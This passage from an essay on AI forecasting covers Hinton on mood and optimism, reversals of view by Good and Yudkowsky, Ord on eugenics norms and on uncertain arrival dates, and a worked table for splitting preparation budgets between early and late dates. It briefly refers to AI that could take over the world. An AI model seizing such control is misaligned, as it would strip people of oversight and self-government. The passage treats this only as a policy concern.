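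Fisher and Severini quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who says that optimists and pessimists about technology differ in mood rather than on technical questions, and that his own worries come from being "mildly depressed". If he is right, confident forecasts about AI may mostly reflect the forecasters' moods.

Bad forecasts of dates don't rule out shaping, because many useful acts don't depend on a date. It is more worrying that Good and Yudkowsky both changed their minds about whether hurrying the singularity would do good or harm. Two cases aren't a proper sample, and people remember dramatic reversals better than opinions that stayed the same. But these reversals suggest favoring projects that someone could stop or undo.

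Forecasts can also fail because people change what they want. Ord points out that between about 1880 and 1920 intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics, and generally assumed that people would use the power to alter future generations once they had it. People now have much of that power but hardly use it. Most came to think it was wrong, so inspectors didn't have to stop them. Ord believes that similar norms could discourage the most reckless AI research, and that analysts underrate this because they expect everyone to follow their incentives. Establishing such norms may be harder with AI, where the incentives are much larger, but the example of eugenics shows that people can shape how a technology is used long before it exists.

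Ord also thinks people make serious mistakes about when advanced AI will arrive. His median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress is 2038, but he can't rule out its arriving within nine months. He says the best summary is "We don't know", but that this doesn't allow a government to pick whichever date suits it. If some experts expect a volcano to erupt within a year and others expect it to take ten, the nearby town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

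Preparing for both an early and a late Singularity can be better than preparing only for the likelier date, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of an early Singularity is 40 per cent and the chance of a late one is 60 per cent, and preparations for one date are useless if it comes at the other. Spending the whole budget on the right date is worth 10 units, and spending half of it is worth 7, because the most useful work is done first. Splitting the budget equally is therefore worth 7 units whichever date is right, while spending it all on the late date is worth 6 on average.

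| Budget | If early | If late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on early | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| All on late | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Half on each | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A government that spent its whole budget preparing for the more probable date would do worse than one that divided it between early and late dates. Ord says that trying to create a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if only two years were left, but could be the most important thing to do if there were ten. He thinks most governments pay too little attention to the early dates, and many people who work on AI safety too little to the late ones. An individual can reasonably specialize in one or the other, as long as not everyone makes the same choice.
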